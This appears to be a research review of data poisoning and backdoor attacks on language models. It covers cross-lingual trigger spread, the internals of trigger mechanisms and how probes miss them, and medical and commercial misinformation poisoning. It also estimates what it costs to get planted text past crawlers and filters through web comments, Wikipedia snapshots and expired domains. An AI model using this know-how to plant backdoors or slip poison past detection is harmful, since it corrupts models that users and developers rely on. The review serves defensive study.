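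The paper's claim of a 99% average success rate across 26 languages comes from a different test of GPT-4o. The researchers kept the request and the trigger in the language they had poisoned, French or Chinese, and changed only the language in which they asked GPT-4o to reply. The test shows that someone who writes a request with the trigger in French and asks for an answer in Yoruba, a West African language, will nearly always get a refusal, but not what happens when the request itself is in Yoruba.

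Yoruba also had the lowest rates of the 26 languages, at 96% after French poisoning and 89% after Chinese.

### Toxicity labels

Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025), in *Char-mander Buse mBackdoor!*, gave three models a narrower task, rating a text's toxicity on a four-level scale. They inserted the meaningless string "cf" into neutral texts in one language and changed the labels to toxic. The poisoning budget was 3.3%. They repeated this for English, Spanish, German, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, and tested every poisoned model in all six languages.

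The paper reports average success rates of 71.6%, 18.4% and 13.5% for the three models, but these averages include tests in the poisoned language. The next table separates those tests from tests in other languages, using the paper's results for each language pair.

| Model | Success in the poisoned language | Success in the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 66.4% |
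| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 55.6% | 10.9% |
| Aya Expanse, 8 billion | 74.8% | 1.2% |

In Aya, the poison worked well in the poisoned language but didn't spread to others. This fits poorly with the explanation in *TUBA*, that models with better multilingual abilities spread backdoors more easily, because Cohere built the Aya models for multilingual use. Beniwal and colleagues think the spread depends on the model's architecture and on how much of each language it saw in pretraining. They compared finished models that differ in both, so they couldn't separate the two effects.

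Hindi was the only one of the six languages from outside Europe. In Gemma, poison in English, Spanish or Italian changed at least 90% of the Hindi ratings, but poison in Hindi changed fewer than 2% of the ratings in any other language, so it would not have worked as a way to attack English. In Llama, Hindi poison changed 36% of German ratings and 25% of Portuguese ones, but only 5% of English ones.

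### The re-test that found no spread

In 2026, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* described a simplified version of the *TUBA* attack on three smaller models, two Llama and one Qwen. The training set had 2,000 examples each in English, Chinese and French. The researchers poisoned 200 examples in either English or Chinese so that the answers mentioned McDonald's. In one version they inserted the phrase at a random point, and in the other they had GPT-5.1 rewrite the answer around it.

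The success rate was 0% in all 24 comparisons, which covered two poisoned languages, two ways of writing the poison, three models, and two other languages tested each time.

The attack also barely worked in English. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, English poison put the phrase into no more than 1% of English answers. A behaviour that the model hasn't learned in one language can't spread to another, so we can't conclude much from the zeros for English poison. Chinese poison worked considerably better in Chinese, so its failure to spread is better evidence that poisoning one language doesn't affect the others.

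### Which differences could explain the gap?

The experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | *TUBA*, BLOOM | *TUBA*, GPT-4o | Beniwal and colleagues | 2026 re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7.1 billion | Undisclosed | 7 to 8 billion | 1 to 4 billion |
| Poison | 1,000 examples in each of two languages | 1,000 examples in one language | 3.3% | 200 examples in one language |
| Trigger | A sentence, translated for each test language | The same | The string "cf" in every language | None described |
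| Planted output | Hate message, refusal or airline name | Refusal | False toxicity label | "McDonald's" |
| Average success in other languages | 49% to 70% | 95% or more | 1% to 66% | 0% |

The training method probably doesn't explain the difference between BLOOM and the re-test, because both groups updated all of the model's parameters, made three passes through the data and used the same learning rate.

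The missing trigger is a more plausible explanation. In *TUBA*, the trigger sentence marked which requests should get the planted answer, and a model could carry that association into another language. In the re-test, nothing in a request seems to have marked it as poisoned. The training set also had 4,000 ordinary examples in English and French. The easiest thing for a model to learn from these data would be to mention McDonald's occasionally, and only in Chinese answers.

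Another experiment in the same paper supports this. When the researchers poisoned 10% of Alpaca so that models would mention McDonald's in any answer, no more than 7.4% of answers did. When they poisoned only 1% of the data so that models would insert a line of code whenever a request concerned the programming language Python, the models did so 65% to 72% of the time.

The wording of the planted phrase may also have contributed. The airline's name can appear unchanged in any language, but the models trained on the Chinese poison learned the Chinese name for McDonald's, which they would be unlikely to write in an English sentence.

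The researchers who ran the re-test say it produced 24 zeros because their models were too small and didn't represent the three languages similarly enough. *TUBA* partly supports the explanation based on size. In BLOOM, the average rate of refusals in the user's language was almost twice as high with 7.1 billion parameters as with 560 million. But size alone doesn't account for the zeros, because the smallest BLOOM was smaller than any model in the re-test, and the attack still succeeded on it at least 14% of the time in the unpoisoned languages, by a rough calculation from the averages.

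The re-test also used fewer poisoned examples, 200 compared with at least 500 in *TUBA*. The difference is smaller than it first appears because the 500 were spread across two languages, but 200 may still have been too few for these settings.

Model family seems to matter in the two studies that found any spread. Gemma was highly vulnerable both in the toxicity study and in *TUBA*, where the attack averaged a 95% success rate across the 12 languages for three of the planted outputs. Llama models were less vulnerable in both studies. In *TUBA*, the hate message and the English refusals appeared in fewer than 12% of tests on Llama 3, even though it scores higher than Gemma on many standard benchmarks. These rates were low partly because Llama 3 tended to write its hate messages and refusals in the user's language, and the main count missed them. Its rates rose when the researchers included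 those answers, but it remained less vulnerable than the other models overall.

GPT-4o's results may also be unusually high because the researchers fine-tuned it on only one language. Without clean examples in other languages, it could not learn to limit the refusals to French or Chinese. A company building a multilingual chatbot would normally train it on many languages at once, as in the BLOOM experiments.

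### No low-resource language was poisoned

Across the three papers, researchers poisoned data in 14 languages: Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Vietnamese. All 14 have a great deal of text online, although some models have learned little of certain ones. Yoruba comes closest to a low-resource language, but the researchers did not poison Yoruba data and only asked GPT-4o to reply in it.

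*TUBA* raises the worry that poison could enter through languages that developers check less carefully. Its experiments make this plausible but don't test it. An attacker would have to write hundreds of requests and answers in the low-resource language, and the model would have to understand them well enough to connect them with other languages. Both *TUBA* and the toxicity study leave low-resource languages to later work. The Malay-Javanese experiment on translation systems is still closer to poisoning through a scarce language, though Javanese isn't very scarce either.

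### Does weak command of a language protect a model?

BLOOM offers a rough test of whether leaving a language out of pretraining protects its speakers, because its pretraining data didn't include German, Russian, Japanese, Korean or Thai. The averages below are for the attack that poisoned Spanish and Indonesian data, and they exclude those two languages.

| Planted output | English, French, Portuguese, Vietnamese and Chinese | German, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Thai |
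|---|---|---|
| Hate message | 96.4% | 11.5% |
| Refusal in English | 99.6% | 39.8% |
| Refusal in the user's language | 85.3% | 12.7% |
| Airline name | 99.1% | 1.2% |

The gap is large for every planted output, including the hate message, which was in English whatever language the user wrote in. The model's ability to write a language therefore can't fully explain the gap.

BLOOM apparently did not recognise the translated trigger. When the researchers left the trigger in English and added it to requests in all 12 languages, the hate message, the English refusals and the airline name each appeared in over 95% of tests on average. The attack must also have worked in the five languages in which BLOOM had little ability, because the average could not otherwise be that high.

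A model's weak command of a language therefore gives little protection when the trigger looks the same in every language. The names of politicians, companies and products often look the same, at least among languages that share a script. But a shared trigger doesn't guarantee that the poison will spread. The trigger "cf" was identical in every language, and the attack on Aya still worked only in the poisoned one.

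These results concern poison that spreads into a language the model knows badly. Poison planted in such a language may not spread easily to others. When the researchers poisoned GPT-3.5 in Thai, the attack succeeded in other languages only 3.7% of the time on average, and they suspect that the model had seen little Thai. In GPT-4o, the average was 95.0%. If better knowledge of Thai explains the difference, small languages will become more useful to attackers as chatbots learn them better.

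BLOOM's results again complicate this, because Russian and Japanese weren't in its pretraining data but were among the four languages from which the hate message spread most readily when the researchers poisoned one language at a time. BLOOM had been fine-tuned on 5,000 examples in each, which may have been enough to connect them with the other languages.

### The Gaperon triggers

A different kind of backdoor, planted in pretraining, lets researchers examine what a model needs to know before it can carry out a planted behaviour. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes three French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The researchers added two harmless triggers, each made of three Latin words. One makes the model switch from English to French, and the other from English to German. As in the language-switching test of Souly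 and colleagues, the second language is only the planted output, so we can't tell from these models whether poison spreads from one language to another.

For each trigger, the training data included 25,600 passages that began in English, contained the trigger and continued in the other language. Each passage appeared once. Godey and colleagues then added the triggers to 1,000 new English documents and counted how often the models switched languages.

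| Model | Switched to French | Switched to German |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The models were trained on vast amounts of French but much less German. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) estimate that German made up less than 1% of the training text. The German trigger still worked almost as well as the French one.

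Even so, Kulumba and colleagues argue that the mechanism requires existing competence in the target language. They tried to trace how both triggers work inside the 8-billion-parameter model, but the German results were too noisy to interpret. They suggest that the model didn't know enough German for their methods to identify the mechanism. However, the German trigger fired 98% of the time, so the noisy results don't mean the backdoor failed.

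The amount of German wasn't small by the standards of scarce languages either. Half a percent of 2 trillion tokens would be 10 billion, about three times as much as all the Basque in the web collection of Oepen and colleagues. The poisoned passages also contained German. To test the claim, researchers would need to plant the same trigger for several languages, including some that barely appear in the model's training data. They would need to check the quality of the output as well as its language, since Godey and colleagues measured only whether the language changed.

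### Borrowed parts

Kulumba and colleagues credit the idea that competence is required to an earlier study of the same models. The workshop paper *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) shows that the triggers reuse parts of the model that normally determine which language it writes. This makes the idea plausible, but the experiments didn't vary a model's proficiency in the target language while holding everything else constant.

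The parts in question are attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. To find those that respond to a trigger, Lasnier and colleagues ran the model on English text followed by a fake trigger of similar length. They then replaced the output of one head with its average output for the real trigger, and measured the change

Δ = log p(y | fake trigger, with the replaced head) − log p(y | fake trigger)

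where y is the first token of a French or German continuation. A large Δ means that the head carries information about the trigger. To find the heads that normally represent a language, they did the same with ordinary text, replacing a head's output for an English passage with its output for passages in the other language.

In the 8-billion-parameter model, the lists of the ten strongest attention heads from each test shared five heads for French and six for German. Across the three models, the overlap was between three and six heads, when chance would produce almost none. Many of the same heads were also active for Italian and Spanish, which had no triggers. A low-resource language might rely on them too, so an attacker may not need the model to have parts dedicated to that language. However, the model might still be unable to write a sensible sentence in it.

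Disabling the shared heads made German text much harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger. It had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues think that extensive French training gave those models alternative ways to produce French. A backdoor that relies on a less familiar language might be easier to disable, but doing so would also weaken the model's ordinary ability in that language.

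### A signal that language probes missed

A trigger that makes a model write French might also produce signs of French inside the model before it writes a word. Kulumba and colleagues looked for these signs with probes, simple classifiers that predict which language a model is processing from its internal activity. They trained one probe for each of the model's 32 layers on 30 pairs of French and English sentences.

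The probes identified ordinary French at every layer. But when English text contained the French trigger, they classified the activity as English through most of the middle and later layers, and did not detect the trigger at all between layers 17 and 26. They detected French again only at the very end.

The signal was still present. The model builds it from the trigger's nine tokens in layers 3 to 7 and holds it at the last position of the text. When the researchers corrupted that position at any single layer, about 95% or more of the trigger's effect disappeared. The final layer is mainly responsible for turning the signal into French words, accounting for about 62% of the measured effect.

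Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels in a direction unrelated to the one that normally separates French from English. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the probes failed, because in roughly the same layers the model had no stable direction for ordinary French to compare the signal with. The results also come from one trigger in one model.

A developer who screens a finished model for unexpected signs of another language could therefore miss this kind of backdoor. Searching for an exact phrase could also fail, because four of the five other orders of the three Latin words still triggered the backdoor at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, a complete reversal, did so 70% of the time. Lasnier and colleagues propose monitoring the shared attention heads instead, although switching those heads off could damage the model's normal use of language.

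## Are rare subjects as exposed as rare languages?

An uncommon disease, a small company or a town councillor may appear on only a few web pages, even in English. In Xu and colleagues' translation experiments, the poison had to outweigh only the clean examples of one word. By the same reasoning, a subject with a dozen genuine pages could be easy to falsify, however much other English text a model is trained on. But the best-known experiments on planted claims used subjects that are not rare, such as vaccines and Boeing aircraft.

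### How many documents a fact needs

Even very large language models recall a fact better when it appears more often in their training text. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) reports this pattern in models with up to 176 billion parameters, based on a count of the training documents that mention the people, places or things in both a question and its answer. It estimates that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training data. Models have improved greatly since then, but Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describe persistent failures on rarely mentioned facts.

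When a model knows little about a subject, planted text has less existing knowledge to override. But a handful of false pages may also be too few for the model to learn from, as in translation. In Churina and colleagues' work, models even shifted more on everyday facts than on specialised ones.

### Medical misinformation at 0.001%

In January 2025, Alber and colleagues at New York University published *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* in *Nature Medicine*. According to the technology site TechSpot, they chose 20 topics in each of three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They used GPT-3.5 to write false articles, then trained models on versions of the Pile, a widely used public training set, in which this misinformation replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one field. The models produced more misinformation on the targeted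 topics and more harmful content on medical subjects that the researchers hadn't targeted.

The researchers measured how often the models' answers contained false or harmful medical claims. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers were still wrong when the researchers cut the misinformation to 0.001% of the training data. That figure includes mistakes a clean model would also have made, so the increase over a clean model is more useful. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes a 4.8% increase in harmful content after the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion tokens with false claims about vaccines.

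The evidence for an effect at this dose is modest. In a summary for doctors, Carew gives a p-value of 0.038, which means a difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if the poison had no effect. He also notes that the study used only one training dataset.

Vaccines are a common topic, and so were most of the others. The Pile contained more than 14 million references to the 60 topics, an average of over 230,000 each. The training data therefore probably included a great deal of genuine text about vaccines alongside the 2,000 false articles, which may be why those articles had such a small effect. It might be much easier to corrupt a model's output about an uncommon disease, but the experiment didn't test one.

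Generating the 2,000 articles cost five dollars, not counting the work of getting them into a training set. The researchers estimated that a similar attack on the largest version of Llama 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than 100 dollars. This estimate assumes that the attacker must keep the poisoned share constant. If an obscure disease has almost no competing text, the number of articles may matter more than their share, as it did in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and far fewer articles might be enough.

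### Benchmarks and fact-checking software

The poisoned medical models did about as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. Such tests usually cover a wide range of medicine, so a model that gives dangerous advice about one vaccine may lose hardly any marks. Tian and Rizoiu found something similar with a general benchmark of 14,042 questions. A model trained on false capital cities scored only 0.31 percentage points lower than one trained on the true ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Both scored about four points below the original model, so the extra training caused most of the decline.

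*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark scores shouldn't be the main evidence that a medical model is safe. They would be even less useful for a rare disease, since a benchmark may have no questions about it.

Alber and colleagues also built software that picks out the medical terms in a model's answer and checks whether the claimed relationship between them appears in a knowledge graph, a database of medical relationships such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, the software caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models, according to NYU Langone, the researchers' medical centre. It works with any model and runs on consumer hardware.

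The 91.9% figure doesn't include false alarms, in which the software flags a true statement. These could be a particular problem with rare diseases, because the software may flag correct advice about a new treatment if the database lacks it. To use the system in a small language, developers would first need software that recognises medical terms in that language.

Some misinformation is also hard to reduce to one false relationship. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, police in New South Wales said that 183 people faced legal action, including 24 charged with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. Tian and Rizoiu further trained a model on text that included 100 passages of such posts, which made up 1.76% of the text. Arson arrests then appeared in 15 of its 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training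 and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts.

The models often failed to reproduce the number 183 but still repeated the claim about arrests. In another test, the misleading wording produced claims of arrests even when the posts gave the correct figure of 24. Software that checked only the number would have missed the falsehood.

### Boeing, Airbus and other famous rivals

Graf and colleagues planted opinions instead of medical claims. The planted texts favoured Boeing over Airbus, Citroen over Renault, and Pfizer over Moderna, for example by claiming that pilots prefer to fly Boeing planes. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the probability a model gave to a favourable answer with the probability it gave to the same answer with the company names swapped.

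Clean models preferred the attacker's company between 51% and 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added before and after instruction tuning on clean data.

| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% poison | Before, 0.01% | Before, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% poison | After, 0.01% | After, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
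| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Before tuning, increasing the poison a hundredfold less than doubled the shift in the largest model. At the lowest rate, 0.001%, larger models shifted more than smaller ones, perhaps because that rate came to about 520,000 planted tokens for the largest model and only 26,000 for the smallest.

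Instruction tuning removed most of the shift in the two largest models at every rate. At the two lower rates, the largest model kept about 20% of the shift and the smallest about 60%. The largest model's remaining shift was only two or three points, and with 20 test questions for each pair of companies, some or all of that could be noise. Texts without question-and-answer labels, which would be harder to filter out, worked about as well before tuning, but afterwards their effect on the two largest models was close to zero.

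Instruction tuning didn't fix the poisoned medical models, according to TechSpot. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the medical study looked for harmful claims in answers, while the other measured preferences between company names. A preference can also be much stronger than its effect on a decision. Tian and Rizoiu's eight models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of direct comparisons, but false choices rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points in a guessing game that relied on their answers.

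Graf and colleagues' experiment may bear on rare subjects even though the companies in it, Boeing and Airbus, are well known. The web has a vast amount of text about both, but few pages compare their after-sales support, the subject of one of the planted claims. A famous subject can include many questions that hardly anyone writes about, and on those questions the planted texts may have little direct competition. Planted texts about a small company would probably have even less, but we would need an experiment with one to know whether it is easier to attack.

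### A disease that nobody had written about

In March 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg in Sweden began posting online about "bixonimania", an eyelid skin condition she had invented and about which no genuine text existed. She then uploaded two fake studies to a preprint server, where researchers share papers before peer review. According to the Hindustan Times' *The fake disease that fooled AI*, major chatbots were describing the disease as real within weeks. Microsoft's Copilot described it as intriguing and relatively rare, and Perplexity put its prevalence at one person in 90,000.

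The chatbots probably found the pages through web search, since developers seldom train and release a new model within weeks of a page's publication. This is therefore weak evidence that two documents can poison training, but it does show that an obscure subject may have little protection even in a widely read language.

Osmanovic Thunström had left clues that almost any English reader could spot. The papers thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy for her work aboard the USS Enterprise, and the author's university did not exist. A peer-reviewed article still cited one of the papers, and the journal retracted the article only after *Nature* contacted it. Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* reports that chatbots were still giving mixed answers two years later. Perplexity called bixonimania an emerging disease, while ChatGPT said it was probably made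 up or a fringe idea.

About a month after *Nature* published the story, ChatGPT told the Hindustan Times columnist that it didn't recognise the term. Millions of people could have checked the English papers, but the correction came only after a prominent journal covered them. Far fewer people could check a false claim in Fijian about a local disease, and it would be unlikely to get that kind of coverage.

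### Can English correct a falsehood in another language?

One possible advantage of a small language is that a model may bring in facts it learned from other languages. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* reports that a model correctly answered some facts in languages whose training text rarely contained them. The researchers attribute this mainly to knowledge learned in English. Identical names probably help, such as "France" and "Paris", which are spelled the same in English and French. Languages in the Latin script benefited across more kinds of facts than languages in other scripts.

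Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, tested this by removing facts from Persian training text. They took a 572-million-parameter model that had learned English and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. The test had 500 facts, each with one correct answer and four plausible wrong ones, such as a country's largest city in place of its capital.

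| Persian training text | Correct answers in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| Complete | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that contain both the subject and the answer | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that mentions the subject | 32.4% |
| With neutral sentences in place of those that mention the subject | 28.0% |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% |

English made up for only a small part of the missing text. When the researchers removed every mention of a subject, the model scored 6.4 percentage points higher than it had before learning any Persian. Even among the facts it knew in English, it got only 39.9% right in Persian.

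The neutral sentences, which mentioned the subject in Persian without revealing the fact, made the model do worse than if it had never seen the name in Persian. Oji and colleagues suggest that the model may have formed a shallow, Persian-only representation of the subject, which weakened what it had learned in English. They also consider a simpler explanation, that repetitive sentences harm training. If the first explanation is right, text planted in a small language could weaken the knowledge a model carries over from English as well as contradict it, but nobody tested that here.

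How well the model transferred facts to Persian depended heavily on the amount of English text about the subject. Subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions got almost no help, while for those with 100,000 to 10 million, the model got about half of the facts it knew in English right in Persian. Globally known subjects and those rooted in the Persian-speaking world were about equally common in the Persian text, but a typical global subject had 196,000 English mentions and a typical Persian-related one had only 284. After the researchers removed the Persian mentions, the model transferred 41.5% of the global facts it knew in English. It transferred 25.0% of the Persian-related ones, no better than a model that had never seen Persian.

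Persian is not a low-resource language, and its script may have made transfer from English harder. Basque and Fijian use the Latin alphabet, so they might benefit more from that transfer. The experiment also removed facts without planting false ones, so it shows how well English data can make up for missing facts but doesn't test whether it can correct false ones.

Falsehoods planted in one language can also affect answers in another. After Churina and colleagues trained models on false English statements, the models gave fewer correct answers in both English and Russian. In English they more often gave the planted answer, while in Russian they more often gave an unclear one, so a Russian speaker would be less likely to get the exact falsehood. The researchers didn't test whether true English text would correct falsehoods planted in Russian.

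Global facts are probably the best protected in a small language. A false capital of France planted in Fijian text competes with everything the model has read about Paris. A false claim about a Fijian local politician might compete with only a handful of genuine pages in Fijian and even fewer in English. Temperature sampling could also repeat that claim many times during training, which it wouldn't normally do for an English page about an equally obscure politician.

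## How much planted text survives crawling and filtering?

Souly and colleagues put their 250 poisoned documents straight into the training set. An outsider has to publish text on the web and hope that a crawler copies it and the developers' filters keep it. If each attempt has a probability p of ending up in the corpus, getting n documents in takes about

attempts = n / p

and each document that arrives costs as much as one attempt divided by p. A small language could change the cost in either direction. Weak filters would raise p, but a shortage of websites and writers could make each attempt more expensive.

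### Sentence pairs and the tools that collect them

Xu and colleagues tested the step at which software extracts sentence pairs from web pages. They downloaded 48 German news pages and their English versions from the UN refugee agency's website. They inserted one sentence pair into a copy of each pair of pages, mistranslating "help refugees" as "stop refugees". They then ran Bitextor, the tool used to build the large public parallel corpus ParaCrawl, with its quality filter on a strict setting. For comparison, they did the same with correct translations.

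On average, Bitextor extracted 35.2% of the poisoned pairs and 42.3% of the clean ones. Extraction rates varied more with sentence length than with poisoning, ranging from 17% to 48% for poisoned pairs and from 24% to 55% for clean ones. The experiment used 144 poisoned pairs, so the seven-point gap amounts to about ten pairs and could be partly due to chance.

At a survival rate of 35%, an attacker who needs 32 pairs in the corpus would have to publish about 90. This estimate applies only to pages a crawler has already copied, because Xu and colleagues assumed that step would succeed. Bitextor also used a German-English dictionary to match the pages. Many small languages have no good dictionary, so the tool might miss more pairs of both kinds.

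Wang and colleagues tested whether two common filters, language identification and a LASER similarity score, would remove the poison from their Malay-Javanese data. LASER is software that turns sentences in many languages into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, so a sentence paired with a bad translation should get a low score. In each test the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring 20% of the data, so a filter no better than chance at detecting poison would leave about 80% of it in place.

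| How the researchers made the poison | Poison left after language identification | Poison left after the similarity filter |
|---|---|---|
| Token injection | 76.1% | 90.7% |
| Token replacement | 99.9% | 97.1% |
| Sentence injection | 50.7% | 99.99% |

Language identification removed about half of the sentence-injection poison, which carries the wrong language labels. Four of the six figures are well above 80%, which means the filters removed ordinary text more readily than poison. For token replacement, Wang and colleagues attribute this to the language model that generated the sentences, which were simple and clean, while much of the original Malay-Javanese data was noisy. Raising the cut-off could therefore remove genuine text faster than planted text.

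The researchers also inserted the same words into an equally large set of Indonesian-English pairs. The similarity score separated poisoned pairs from clean ones less well in Malay-Javanese than in Indonesian-English, and adding random words to a Malay-Javanese pair even tended to raise its score. This is some of the most direct evidence that a standard filter works worse with less data, although it compares only two language pairs and Malay-Javanese isn't especially scarce.

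### Comments on other people's websites

Training text for language models doesn't have to come in pairs, so an attacker can plant it in more places. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment posted on someone else's web page would reach a training set by multiplying three rates.

| Condition | Share |
|---|---|
| A page in the crawl has comments | 3.4% |
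| Software that extracts the page's text keeps the planted comment | 71.9% |
| The page then passes the developers' filters | 5.5% |

The result is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

The first rate comes from a scan of 181,857 pages in a late 2025 Common Crawl snapshot. To measure the others, the researchers replaced comments in copies of the pages with planted text. They then applied the filters for Dolma 3, a public corpus used to train the Olmo language models. Rules on features like length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, an English filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality filter kept 47.1% of the remainder. Removing duplicates made no difference.

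Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, so the planted text made only a modest difference. Using GPT-4.1 to revise the planted comments over several rounds to pass the filters didn't significantly raise the survival rate. Most of the losses were probably due to the rest of the page, which a commenter can't change.

At a success rate of 0.13%, getting 250 documents into the corpus would take roughly 190,000 attempts. An attempt here means any page drawn from the crawl, including the 96.6% without comments, so only a little over 6,000 of the 190,000 pages would have comments.

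However, in a separate count of pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that at most 23% let people post without an account. Counting only those pages would lower the rate to about 0.03% and raise the number of attempts to about 820,000. The researchers' own range is 100,000 to 1 million attempts, which allows for a lower rate than they measured.

The estimate also leaves out three things that would make the attack harder: spam protection that isn't visible in a copy of the page, moderators who delete the comment, and the chance that the crawler doesn't come back after the attacker posts it. An attacker would have to comment on every suitable page in Common Crawl to reach 0.13% of documents, which Graf and colleagues point out would be more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3.

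Another problem with combining the two studies is that they used different kinds of text. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments each contained hundreds of random tokens, while the planted comments in the survival test were short, fluent questions and answers. Pages of gibberish might pass the filters less often, and 250 fluent comments might not be enough to change what a model says.

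Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini, 65.3% of planted claims survived, compared with 6.7% of the trigger strings in another attack and about 1% of planted gibberish. Rewriting would therefore stop most backdoors that depend on an unusual trigger string but leave many false claims in place.

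Online advertising doesn't work as a way to put text on other people's pages for a crawler to collect. The same researchers found no text adverts in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. An advert usually loads from another server after the page opens, so the crawler doesn't save its text.

### From an English pipeline to a small language

Dolma 3's filters are designed for English and would almost always reject a page in Basque or Fijian. A Fijian corpus would be built from different pages with different filters, so all three rates could be different. No published study appears to give a comparable figure for a small language, so Graf and colleagues' suggestion that such languages are easier to fill with planted text is still untested.

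Comments would be a poor way to plant text in the smallest languages. The web collection of Burchell and colleagues has only 272 documents in Nuer, so there may be far fewer than 6,000 Nuer pages with comments. A Nuer comment under an English article wouldn't help much, because language-identification software usually assigns one language to the whole document. An attacker would probably have to publish new pages, and nobody seems to have measured how often crawlers find new pages in such languages.

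The nearest available figure is for Slovak, which has about five million speakers. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) examined the 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb2. They found that machine-generated spam from a network of 2,851 addresses on free hosting services made up 5.32% of the documents and 12.3% of the words. In one 2023 crawl, it made up 38.7% of the Slovak documents.

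These pages had passed FineWeb2's filters, and 86.6% of them would also have passed stricter limits on language and duplication. A native speaker read 19 of them without knowing where they came from and judged about three quarters to be junk or not Slovak. The software classified the pages as ordinary Slovak, and they weren't similar enough to one another to count as duplicates.

The network is spam, and Šuppa and colleagues don't suggest that anyone built it to influence a language model. We don't know how many pages its makers published, so we can't use the 5.32% to calculate what fraction of them survived crawling and filtering. The network does show that a single operation can supply a large part of a medium-sized language's corpus. The same 1.4 million pages would be a far smaller share of an English corpus.

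### Deliberate poison in real crawls

Some opponents of AI already try to spoil its training data. One method is a "tarpit", which traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste their time. Another is a service that feeds crawlers text and code containing deliberate errors. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched for the output of such tools in real corpora.

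Common Crawl had stored 564 distinct documents from three sites mentioned on Reddit. The researchers then searched FineWeb, the English counterpart of FineWeb2, for 36 tarpit pages that Common Crawl had captured in two crawls, and found one. That is a rate of 2.8%, but with only 36 pages the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. The 2.8% also doesn't account for pages that Common Crawl never captured.

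Tarpit text is largely incoherent, and well-written falsehoods might pass filters more often. Zhang and colleagues ran code from the error-making service through a public set of filters for programming data, and 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code. The planted code passed because the filters test whether code looks normal. When the researchers checked a sample of it by hand, they found mistakes such as broken logic in about two thirds.

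The experiment used only English text and programming languages. Incorrect code can follow every formal rule of its language and still do the wrong thing, much as a grammatical Fijian sentence can be false.

### Wikipedia snapshots and expired web domains

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines more direct routes. Its hypothetical attackers change sources they already know a dataset will include, so they don't depend on a crawler selecting their pages.

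Wikipedia is one such source. Developers usually train on periodic copies of it, not on the live site. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but any copy made before then keeps the false text. The researchers made no edits themselves, but they estimated from records of past edits that an attacker could have got a malicious edit into the copy for 6.5% of English articles.

Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis for 35 other languages and got rates from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Of these Wikipedias, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, mainly because outsiders could predict the timing of the copies more accurately. The calculation ignores blocked accounts and limits on rapid editing, and the researchers think such high rates are unlikely in practice. The analysis also leaves out the smallest languages, since even Tagalog had too little data for a reliable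 estimate.

The same number of bad edits may do more harm in a small language because more of its corpus comes from Wikipedia. Wikipedia supplies most of the documents in the Bashkir corpus described earlier, but fewer than one in a thousand in Dolma 3. False text might also stay on a small Wikipedia longer if few volunteers are watching, and then it would hardly matter when the copy was made.

The other route used expired web domains. Some image datasets are only lists of captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, someone else can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that controlling 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large datasets, would have cost at most $60 a year.

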